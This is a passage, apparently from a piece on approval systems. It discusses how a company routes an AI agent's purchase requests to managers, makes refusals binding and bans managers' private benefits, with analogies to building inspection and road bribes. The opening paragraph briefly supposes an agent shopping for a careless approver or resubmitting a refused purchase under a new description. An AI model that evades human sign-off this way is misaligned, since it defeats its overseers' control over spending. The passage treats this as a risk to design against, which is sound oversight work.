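A company can send an agent's purchase request to the next manager if the first doesn't answer within, say, two hours. If the first manager refuses and gives a reason, her refusal binds the other managers unless an appeal overturns it. The agent can then get past a slow manager but can't keep asking until it finds a careless one. The managers also need to see one another's refusals, or the agent could submit the same purchase again under a different description.

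### Banning private benefits

A company can also try to reduce the manager's share to zero by forbidding her to gain anything from a team waiting for her signature. The ban has to cover every kind of concession, not just money. Limits on permit conditions similarly restrict demands that benefit the public.

A ban on bribes alone isn't enough, because a private inspector who hopes for more work from a builder has a financial interest in approving, even if no one offers anything improper. The panel proposes giving the legal decisions to public bodies that don't depend on builders' business, while private firms continue to offer other services to clients.

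Public ownership doesn't guarantee independence either. The panel points out that a council can be in charge of a renovation and also inspect it, as the Grenfell inquiry found in Kensington and Chelsea. The equivalent rule in a company would stop a manager from approving purchases for a project she runs.

Such rules can exclude the people who understand the work best. The manager who shares the research team's machines may know best whether the team needs more. The company could let her advise and have someone else sign, but the signer would need time to understand her advice.

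Bans on private benefits are also hard to enforce against quiet favours. The payments on Indonesian roads were already illegal, and drivers still made thousands of them. Even an honest manager may leave a request unopened because she gains nothing by signing quickly, so a ban doesn't replace a time limit.
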